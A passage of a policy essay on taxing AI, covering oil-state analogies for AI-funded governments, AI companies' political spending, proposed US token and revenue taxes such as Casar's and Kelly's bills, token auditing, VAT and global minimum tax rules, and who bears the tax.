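The largest difference is that oil rulers still need soldiers and officials. Andersen and colleagues describe how these rulers spend oil money to keep the armed forces loyal. In their data, state violence didn't increase when oil production fell and protests grew, and they infer that governments were either unable or unwilling to crack down. A ruler with automated police wouldn't need to buy loyalty, could survive a fall in revenue more easily, and would have less reason to spend money on keeping people content.

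Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the worst regimes depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. Machines could end that dependence. The comparison with oil therefore probably overstates the danger to a democracy in the early years of AI, when people still staff the state, and understates it if AI ever replaces them.

### AI companies' money in politics

Wealth can also shape tax law before a government becomes dependent on it, and the AI industry's election spending is already large. Leading the Future, a network of American campaign groups, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action. The two groups disagreed mainly about how strictly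 governments should regulate AI and whether American states should write their own rules. Neither began as a campaign about tax, so these sums show how much the industry can spend on politics, but not that its spending has secured a tax law.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a well-designed tax, and OpenAI has considered giving the government a 5% stake. But a company can support a tax in principle and still fight the version that would cost it most. A token tax on households would fall largely on customers, while the Sanders bill would take half of each company's shares. The bills that companies spend money to defeat will be more informative than their position on a tax in general.

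Such spending is attractive because a tax could cost companies far more. Even the small electricity tax that Andrea Salinas proposed would cost data centres $1.76 billion a year, or $17.6 billion over ten years. If they couldn't pass the cost on, a $100 million campaign would pay for itself by lowering the tax's chance of becoming law by just 0.6 percentage points. AI companies that disagree about regulation would share an interest in defeating a tax that hit all of them.

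The bargaining theory also predicts this. Today AI companies have to spend money to get ministers to listen to them on tax. If they provided most of the government's revenue, ministers would have to listen anyway.

### Safeguards for a state that lives on AI

A government funded by AI revenue could promise by law to pay everyone an equal share of it. Suppose it pays £10,000 a year to each of 50 million people and wants to save £25 billion. If it can choose whose payments to cut, it can halve those of the 5 million people least likely to vote for it. If the law requires equal payments, it has to cut everyone's by £500, including its own supporters'.

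Alaska's experience shows the limits of such a law. An ordinary statute set the formula for the state's oil dividend, but the governor vetoed about half of the money in 2016. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the legislature still had to approve the payment each year, despite the formula. Paying everyone equally prevented the state from singling people out, but not from cutting everyone's dividend. The state's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, and the capital has survived. One state is thin evidence, but it suggests putting the payment in the constitution.

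A state could also keep taxing everyone a little, even if it doesn't need the money. Weigel's results offer some support for this, since being on the tax register was enough to get people involved. But residents of Kananga could bargain because the government wanted their money, and a state with plenty of AI revenue could ignore a threat not to pay. Paler's results also weaken the case, because people felt that the budget was theirs when they believed taxes paid for much of it, and a symbolic tax would pay for almost none of it.

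Publishing clear accounts has better experimental support. During the same campaign in Blora, some participants received figures on what the district government spent. Those who learned that the government was doing worse than they had thought became more active and less willing to support the incumbent. People who received the figures were also keener to stay informed. Since people who live on windfalls are less likely to look for such figures, a state funded by AI should send the figures out with every payment.

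Governments can also let citizens help decide how to spend the money. IGC's *Can participatory budgeting build government legitimacy and tax revenues in weak states?* reports that online town halls on the budget in Sierra Leone could make residents see the government as more legitimate. But only supporters of the incumbent became more willing to pay their taxes. Such consultation also depends on the government's goodwill, because residents cannot punish a government that stops consulting them.

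Davidson and supporters of universal basic capital suggest giving people their own capital, which would provide more leverage. But the bargaining theory would apply only if people could move or withhold that wealth. An account that the government runs and can freeze would give them little more power than a monthly payment.

None of these measures would restrain a ruler who could enforce any order with machines. Requiring a person's consent for certain decisions in the army, police and courts would preserve people's ability to refuse. The evidence for this requirement is indirect and comes from oil states, where rulers had to spend heavily to keep soldiers loyal. The requirement would also be hard to maintain if rival countries automated their armies.

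Timing may matter as much as design. Norway was a working democracy before it found oil. Similarly, a country that wants constitutional limits on how its government uses AI revenue should adopt them while most voters still work and pay tax.

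## Can AI output be measured, and taxed where it is used?

Governments can tax AI where customers use it, because AI companies already bill their customers and many countries already collect VAT from foreign sellers. Taxing the bill is much easier than counting tokens. Counting is useful mainly when there is no bill, such as when a company gives its AI away or runs a model for itself. Profits are harder to tax than sales, and a country without AI companies can tax very little of those profits.

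### Casar's bill

The stated purpose of Representative Greg Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) is to tax "artificial intelligence token usage", but in practice most AI companies would probably pay it on their revenue.

Casar introduced the bill on 6 August. Each year, a company that develops large AI models or sells access to them would owe the larger of two amounts, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. The first is 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processed. The second is 3% of what customers paid for its AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies.

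If a company sold $100 million of tokens at the market price, the token calculation would give $2 million and the revenue calculation $3 million, so it would pay $3 million. The token calculation gives the larger amount only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. That could happen with a chatbot that most people use for free. If it processed tokens worth $200 million and earned $100 million from subscribers, its owner would owe $4 million.

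Casar told the New York Times that taxing the higher amount would stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token, according to an extract in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*. But the token calculation uses the tokens' value, so a company would gain little by redefining them anyway. The rule is more useful against companies that give AI away or bundle it with other products.

Both rates rise if unemployment goes above 5% on the U-4 measure, which includes people who have given up looking for work. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in a national emergency.

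The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in 17 fields, including child care, housing and local news. The jobs would have to be full-time, with health insurance comparable to what federal employees get and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. People, rather than machines, would have to do the main work.

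At its starting rate of 3%, the tax would pay for a fairly small jobs programme. If AI spending reached $1.4 trillion, as in the optimistic scenario that Cato's Michel cites, and all of it counted as taxable revenue, the tax would raise $42 billion, enough for 600,000 jobs at $70,000 each. Hiring 5 million people would cost $350 billion, a quarter of that spending, so the rate would have to rise far above 3% in the emergency the bill is meant for.

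Economists generally advise against taxing things that firms use to produce. Asked why he would do so, Rep. Greg Casar replied that AI use would grow along with unemployment, whereas profits might have nothing to do with AI. But AI use could also boom while firms kept hiring. The computer scientist Serena Booth, quoted in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), says the tax would raise little if predictions of mass job losses proved wrong. That doesn't follow, because companies would owe 3% of their AI revenue even if unemployment were low.

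### Kelly's 10 kilobytes

Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September. It would tax digital advertising revenue, AI use and AI companies' "excess profits", according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The revenue would go into a fund for workers, which would start with $30 billion from the government and repay it over time. Among other things, the fund would help raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of lost wages for 26 weeks.

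The bill's tax on AI use puts a price on "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data, as the tax columnist Andrew Leahey (2026) points out. Kilobytes measure the size of data, which can be very different from the amount of computing used to produce it. Ten kilobytes hold about 1,700 words of plain English, so a mathematical proof that took a data centre all night to compute might fit into one unit, while a ten-megabyte video clip would count as 1,000.

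File formats would also affect the tax. A picture might take up 3 megabytes uncompressed and 300 kilobytes compressed, so compressing it would cut the tax by 90%. In the most common text encoding, a Hindi character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one. Kilobytes do have one advantage over tokens, since a kilobyte means the same thing at every company.

### Cuban's 50 cents and Amodei's 3%

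*Taxing the Machine*, a post by the blogger ranbeer, reports that the investor Mark Cuban has suggested charging commercial AI providers less than 50 cents per million tokens. It puts the market for AI that companies connect to their own software at about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month in late 2025. A tax of the full 50 cents would have raised $9 billion a year worldwide, about 0.2% of US federal revenue, if it hadn't reduced use. The token count is rough, and use has grown since.

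In an interview with Axios in May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested the 3% "token tax" that people associate with the company. It would tax revenue from the use of models, with no fixed charge per token. Osmonbekov reports that Amodei called it a "reasonable solution to the problem", although it would be against his own economic interest. The rate matches the starting rate on revenue in Casar's bill. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay 10% on its token use.

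Small differences in wording can greatly change the size of such a tax. During his campaign for governor of California, Tom Steyer proposed "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data" that large AI companies process, Bloomberg Government reported. Steyer gave no figure for the fraction, but if a unit means one token, even a hundredth of a cent comes to $100 per million tokens, 200 times Cuban's upper limit.

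Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, planned a tax on AI companies' revenue that they couldn't deduct from their taxable profits, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). With a 21% profit tax, a deductible revenue tax of $100 costs a profitable company only $79, so a nondeductible one at the same rate would cost it about a quarter more.

Ramzanali's list of 34 options includes token taxes and revenue taxes as separate entries in the group of taxes on AI companies and products. Cuban's charge is a true token tax, Amodei's is a revenue tax, and Casar's combines the two.

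### The same charge on a cheap and an expensive model

A fixed charge per token raises the price of the cheapest AI by the largest percentage. Suppose one model costs 50 cents per million tokens and another costs $10, and customers spend $1 million on each. The table compares Cuban's upper limit with a 3% tax on sales, assuming sellers add the tax to the price and customers keep buying the same number of tokens.

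| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens before tax | $0.50 | $10.00 |
| Tokens that customers buy | 2 trillion | 100 billion |
| Price with a charge of 50 cents per million | $1.00 (+100%) | $10.50 (+5%) |
| Revenue from that charge | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Price with a 3% tax on sales | $0.515 (+3%) | $10.30 (+3%) |
| Revenue from that tax | $30,000 | $30,000 |

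The fixed charge raises far more, but 95% of it comes from the cheap model, and in practice many of that model's customers would use it less or switch. The expensive model costs 20 times as much as the cheap one before the charge but only 10.5 times as much afterwards, which gives its developer an advantage. That is an odd result for a tax meant to limit the power of the largest AI companies. The expensive model can probably also do more of a skilled worker's job.

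A lower charge would do less damage but would still fall more heavily on cheaper models. At 1.5 cents per million tokens, it would be 3% of the cheap model's price and 0.15% of the expensive one's.

A fixed charge per token protects revenue because it takes a larger share of each sale as prices fall. If the price of tokens halves and customers buy twice as many, the charge raises twice as much, while a percentage tax on sales raises the same amount as before.

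### Why tokens are a poor unit

Casar argued in The American Prospect that AI companies already track tokens because they need to know what to charge their largest customers. But each company counts in its own way. A tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, might treat "unbelievable" as one token in one model and as three in another ("un", "believ" and "able"). The same sentence can also produce different counts in Greek and in English. Holtz-Eakin objects that nobody can say what one token is, and these differences give his objection some force against a fixed charge.

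A company could therefore cut its tax bill by changing its tokeniser. If it made its average token twice as long and charged twice as much for each, customers would pay the same for the same text, but the company would owe half as much under a fixed tax per token. Irwin and colleagues aren't very worried about this, because they expect the tax to encourage more efficient tokenisers that save energy. That may happen, but the tax would fall by half even if the energy saving were tiny. They are more concerned about differences between languages and would set separate rates for them.

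Hidden reasoning makes the count harder to check. Many models generate long reasoning before they answer, and customers often can't see all of it. An answer of 500 tokens might follow 20,000 tokens of reasoning. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens would come to about one cent if the reasoning counted and a fortieth of a cent if it didn't. If the company reported only 5,000 tokens of reasoning, neither the customer nor a tax inspector could easily prove it wrong.

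Even a perfect count of tokens is a poor measure of the work's value. A model might use 50,000 tokens to read a contract and find a costly mistake, saving a lawyer an hour. A teenager might use 5 million tokens talking to a character in a game. If every token were taxed at the same rate, the tax on the game would be 100 times the tax on the legal work.

### AI that nobody sells

A bank can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, and run it on its own computers. The bank then has no AI bill to tax. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem for their proposal because no cloud company stands between the model's user and the tax authority.

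One proposal is to research an international register of advanced chips and ways for the chips to record how their owners use them. A register could show that a bank owned 1,000 chips, but not whether the bank used them to answer customers or to calculate the risk on mortgages. It would also miss smaller models that run on ordinary laptops.

Casar's bill would tax the company that deploys an open-weight model if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. Suppose two insurers install the same model. One lays off 50 claims handlers, and the other keeps its staff but doubles its customers without hiring. The first clearly owes the tax, but an inspector would have to decide whether the second does too, because it avoided hiring perhaps 50 people. Oberson's imputed salary for robots has the same weakness.

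The number of firms that would run their own models to avoid the tax depends on its rate. A firm that spends $1 million a year on AI services would save $30,000 by escaping a 3% tax, which is less than the cost of one engineer to run its own model. A modest percentage tax would therefore lose little revenue to self-hosting. Escaping Cuban's charge would save the same firm up to $1 million if it used the cheap model in the table.

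VAT largely avoids the problem of measuring AI output, because the government doesn't need to know how a firm produced what it sells. If a law firm uses its own model to draft a will and charges the client £500, the client pays VAT on the £500, just as if a person had drafted it. However, the government collects no extra tax for the use of AI, and the method doesn't work for banks and others whose services carry no VAT.

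### Tokens, calculations, revenue or electricity

Each possible basis for an AI tax gives companies a different way to reduce what they owe.

| Basis of the tax | Who already records it | How a company could owe less for the same AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The seller, for billing | Use longer tokens or under-report hidden reasoning |
| Calculations | The data centre, roughly | Make the model more efficient or run it abroad |
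| Revenue | The seller and its customers | Bundle AI with other products or sell it cheaply to a related company |
| Electricity | The power company | Buy more efficient chips, generate its own power or run the model abroad |

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing calculations. They imagine a model that writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens and later needs only half the calculations to do it. The website replaces as much human work as before, but a tax on calculations falls by half while a token tax stays the same. This is a fair objection to taxing calculations, but a token tax can fail in the same way, because it would also fall if the model came to write the same code with half as much hidden reasoning.

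They concede that calculations may be easier to audit and that a government could tax both. Regulators already use the number of calculations to decide which models certain rules cover, as in the EU's AI Act and the Sanders bill. But a threshold requires much less accuracy than a tax. If a model used three times as many calculations as the threshold, a 20% error wouldn't change whether the rules applied, but it would change a tax bill by 20%.

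Electricity use is the easiest to measure, since data centres have meters, and the tax Elizabeth Warren wants would rely on it. But a meter can't distinguish electricity used for AI from electricity used for video streaming or online banking. The government would also need to define a data centre. Ron Wyden's plan, for example, has to leave out internet infrastructure, according to the Senate Finance Committee (2026).

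Revenue is the best basis where a company sells AI by itself, because tax authorities already know how to check sales. The main weakness is bundling. Suppose a company sells office software with a built-in AI assistant for £120 a year. A 3% tax comes to £1.80 if the company attributes £60 of the price to AI, but only 30p if it attributes £10. The government could check the company's figure by multiplying the tokens that customers used by the price of similar tokens elsewhere. Casar's combination makes sense for such bundles, even though the token calculation would rarely determine what an ordinary seller owes.

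### Three stages of auditing

Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies, which rent computers to many AI developers, should check token counts for the government. These companies already record how much computing their customers use and for what kind of work. They would also record token counts, without exposing what people wrote, and the tax authority would compare their figures with the developers'. If one stage of checking failed, the cloud company would go on to the next.

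The first stage is a black-box audit, in which the auditor sees a model's inputs and outputs but not its inner workings. But the same text can be split into tokens in several valid ways, so a developer could report the smallest count. A developer could also run one model under another's name, which matters if the tax rate differs between models. The auditor also can't see the model's hidden reasoning.

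Researchers have some ideas for solving these problems. One is a watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's output that might help to identify the model and confirm the token count. But a watermark in the answer doesn't show how long the model reasoned first. Another is to estimate the amount of reasoning from the question and answer. This seems unlikely to be accurate enough for a tax bill, because a model can reason briefly or at length before giving the same answer. The most promising is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that could count tokens as the model produces them, but it would have to do so without slowing the model much or revealing private data.

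If the first audit fails, the cloud company would apply a norm, the average number of tokens for each type of model. If the norm were 2,000 tokens per request, a developer that reported 1,200 would pay tax on 2,000, which is unfair if 1,200 is correct. The larger problem is that a developer that uses 5,000 could report 2,000, match the norm and avoid tax on the other 3,000. The averages would also go out of date quickly as AI agents took on longer tasks.

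The idea comes from Norway, which sets a norm price for crude oil so that oil companies can't lower their tax by selling cheaply to their own affiliates. Norway sets only the price and still has to measure the quantity. An equivalent for AI would be a standard price for each model's tokens, which is easier to set than a standard quantity because many developers publish their prices.

The last stage is a white-box audit, in which outside auditors get enough access to the model to confirm the count. Developers would resist because their models are trade secrets. Irwin and colleagues therefore want to keep it as a backstop, but they admit it is the only stage that would work today. Yet their comparison of seven taxes rates the token tax's "auditability" as high.

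The cloud company may also be the developer, as when Google runs its Gemini models in its own data centres. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules to a combined company, but that company would be checking itself, so the government would still need an independent auditor.

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax set as a percentage of the bill, which would make much of this system unnecessary. At a 10% rate, a developer owes 10 cents on a $1 sale, however many tokens the customer bought. Inspectors could compare the developer's reported sales with card payments and bank records, as they do for other online services. The counting problems matter for a fixed charge per token, and for AI that a company gives away, bundles or uses itself.

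Token audits are worth paying for only if they bring in enough extra revenue, compared with a simpler tax on the same sales, to cover their cost. Irwin and colleagues use a weaker comparison to answer the complaint about bureaucracy, saying its cost would be tiny next to the revenue governments stand to lose as AI replaces workers.

### One subscription, four countries

Suppose a household in the invented country, which has a 20% VAT and a 25% tax on profits, pays £100 for an AI assistant. As in the first example of an AI company, the seller has £60 of running costs and £40 of profit. This time, its servers are in a second country, the rights to the model belong to an affiliate in a third, and the parent company is in a fourth. The seller books £4 of its profit in the second country and £36 in the third.

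| Country | Its connection to the sale | Tax it collects |
|---|---|---|
| First | The household lives there | £20.00 of VAT |
| Second | The servers are there | £1.00 of profit tax at 25%, plus property and electricity taxes |
| Third | An affiliate owns the rights to the model | £1.80 of profit tax at 5% |
| Fourth | The parent company is there | Possibly some tax on the affiliate's profit |

The household's country collects the most, even though the company has no office there. Moving the servers or the rights to the model wouldn't change the £20. The seller can work out where a customer lives from the billing address, the bank card and the internet connection. A few customers might disguise their location, but most wouldn't bother for a cheap subscription.

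The profit is much easier to move. Multinationals do this by transferring intellectual property and by what Irwin and colleagues call earnings stripping, in which a company pays interest to a foreign affiliate and deducts it from its taxable profit at home. If the company in the example moved the last £4 of profit to the third country, the second country would lose its £1 in tax and the third would gain 20p.

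### Digital services taxes and the 15% minimum

Several countries tried to tax technology companies' local business with a digital services tax, a charge on revenue from certain online services. The UK introduced one in 2020, at 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. A similar tax of 3% on AI subscriptions would give the household's country another £3. An AI assistant doesn't clearly fit the British categories, so the UK would probably need to amend its law to tax AI this way.

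The US has fought these taxes because they mostly apply to American companies. In May 2025, the House passed a bill that would have raised US taxes on investors from countries with such taxes, as Bloomberg Government's *‘Revenge Tax’* (2025) reported. The extra tax would have reached 20 percentage points in the House version and 15 in the Senate's, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate GOP’s ‘Revenge Tax’ Still Packs Punch Despite Changes*. Congress dropped the measure after G7 countries reached an understanding with the US on the global minimum tax in June 2025. Canada gave up its digital services tax that month to keep trade talks going.

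Most countries agreed on the global minimum tax in 2021. Multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million are supposed to pay at least 15% on their profits in every country where they operate. In the example, the third country charges only 5%, so the company would owe another 10% of £36, or £3.60, ignoring an allowance for staff and equipment. The third country can collect this top-up itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

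In January 2026, the OECD announced an agreement that exempts groups with US parents from the top-ups that other countries could collect, on the grounds that the US has its own minimum taxes. A low-tax country can still charge these groups its own top-up, but the countries that had the most reason to collect from American AI companies no longer can.

The household's country would have gained little even without the exemption. The rules divide the final top-up among countries according to where a group has employees and physical equipment, and in the example the group has neither there. The minimum tax was meant to stop countries from undercutting each other on tax, and was never likely to raise much money for countries that only buy AI.

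### Countries that only buy AI

Irwin and colleagues see a token tax as a way for poorer countries to share in AI's gains, because each country would tax its own residents' use. Their version exempts business customers and applies only to AI companies above a certain size, which would limit the revenue.

Suppose firms in a country buy £900 million of AI services a year and households buy £100 million, all from abroad. A 10% tax on household purchases raises £10 million. If 40% of the sellers' revenue is profit, £400 million of profit leaves the country. Taxing firms' purchases too would raise another £90 million if they kept buying as much, but it would make local businesses less competitive.

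The size limit could cause trouble with the US. In a country with no large AI companies of its own, the tax would apply only to foreign ones, which was the American complaint about digital services taxes. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, and they cite the EU, which passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. Companies can't easily abandon a market as large as the EU, but a small country acting alone would be much more exposed to tariffs, and an AI company might stop serving it.

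Ordinary VAT is a safer choice. About 170 countries have one, and because it covers domestic and foreign products alike, it is hard to portray as an attack on American companies. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government that countries should extend VAT to digital services it doesn't yet cover. For many poorer countries, making foreign sellers register for VAT would raise more money than creating a token tax with the same small base.

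VAT still does not tax the £400 million of profit. To reach it, a country can withhold tax from payments to foreign companies. Since 2021, the United Nations' model tax treaty has included an article that allows this for automated digital services. A 3% charge on the firms' £900 million would raise £27 million. But the article has no legal force until two countries adopt it in a treaty, and the US has little reason to agree.

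### Who would bear the tax

AI companies would send the tax to the government, but their customers might end up paying it. Steyer's campaign said his tax would apply to large-scale corporate use and not to consumers. But if it raised a supermarket's costs, shoppers would pay some of the increase through higher food prices.

In a competitive market, how a tax is split between buyers and sellers depends on how easily each can adjust. If s is the percentage by which supply rises when the price goes up by 1%, and d is the percentage by which demand falls, buyers bear s/(s + d) of a small tax. The best estimate of d for AI services is about 1.1, from Demirer and colleagues. When chips are scarce and sellers can't expand quickly, s might be 0.5, and buyers would bear 31% of the tax. Over several years, sellers can build as many data centres as are profitable, and if s rose to 5, buyers would bear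 82%.

A token tax would therefore take more from AI owners during a chip shortage than after it. Owners would also bear more of the tax if they earned large rents that competitors couldn't remove. But these values of s are only illustrative, and nobody has measured who pays a token tax, because no country has had one long enough to study.

AI developers could pass a tax on AI output to their customers, as some companies did with digital services taxes. After the UK introduced its 2% tax in 2020, Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2% and Google added 2% to the price of British advertisements. Those companies had customers with few alternatives. AI developers compete harder for business customers, who can often switch models, but switching would not help customers avoid a tax that applied to every developer.

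Irwin and colleagues worry that higher prices could stop people who can barely afford AI from using it. They propose computer simulations of how firms and households would respond, though these can't replace data on how real customers react to price changes. A government could protect poorer users by exempting the first few pounds of a monthly subscription from the tax, or by paying them a rebate from the revenue.

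The problem is worst for small countries. A developer that sells worldwide has no reason to accept less from customers in a country that provides 0.1% of its sales, because it can use the same chips to serve people elsewhere. That makes s very large there, and local customers bear nearly the whole tax. Their government can spend the revenue on schools or hospitals, but hardly any of it comes from the foreign owners whose gains the tax was supposed to share.
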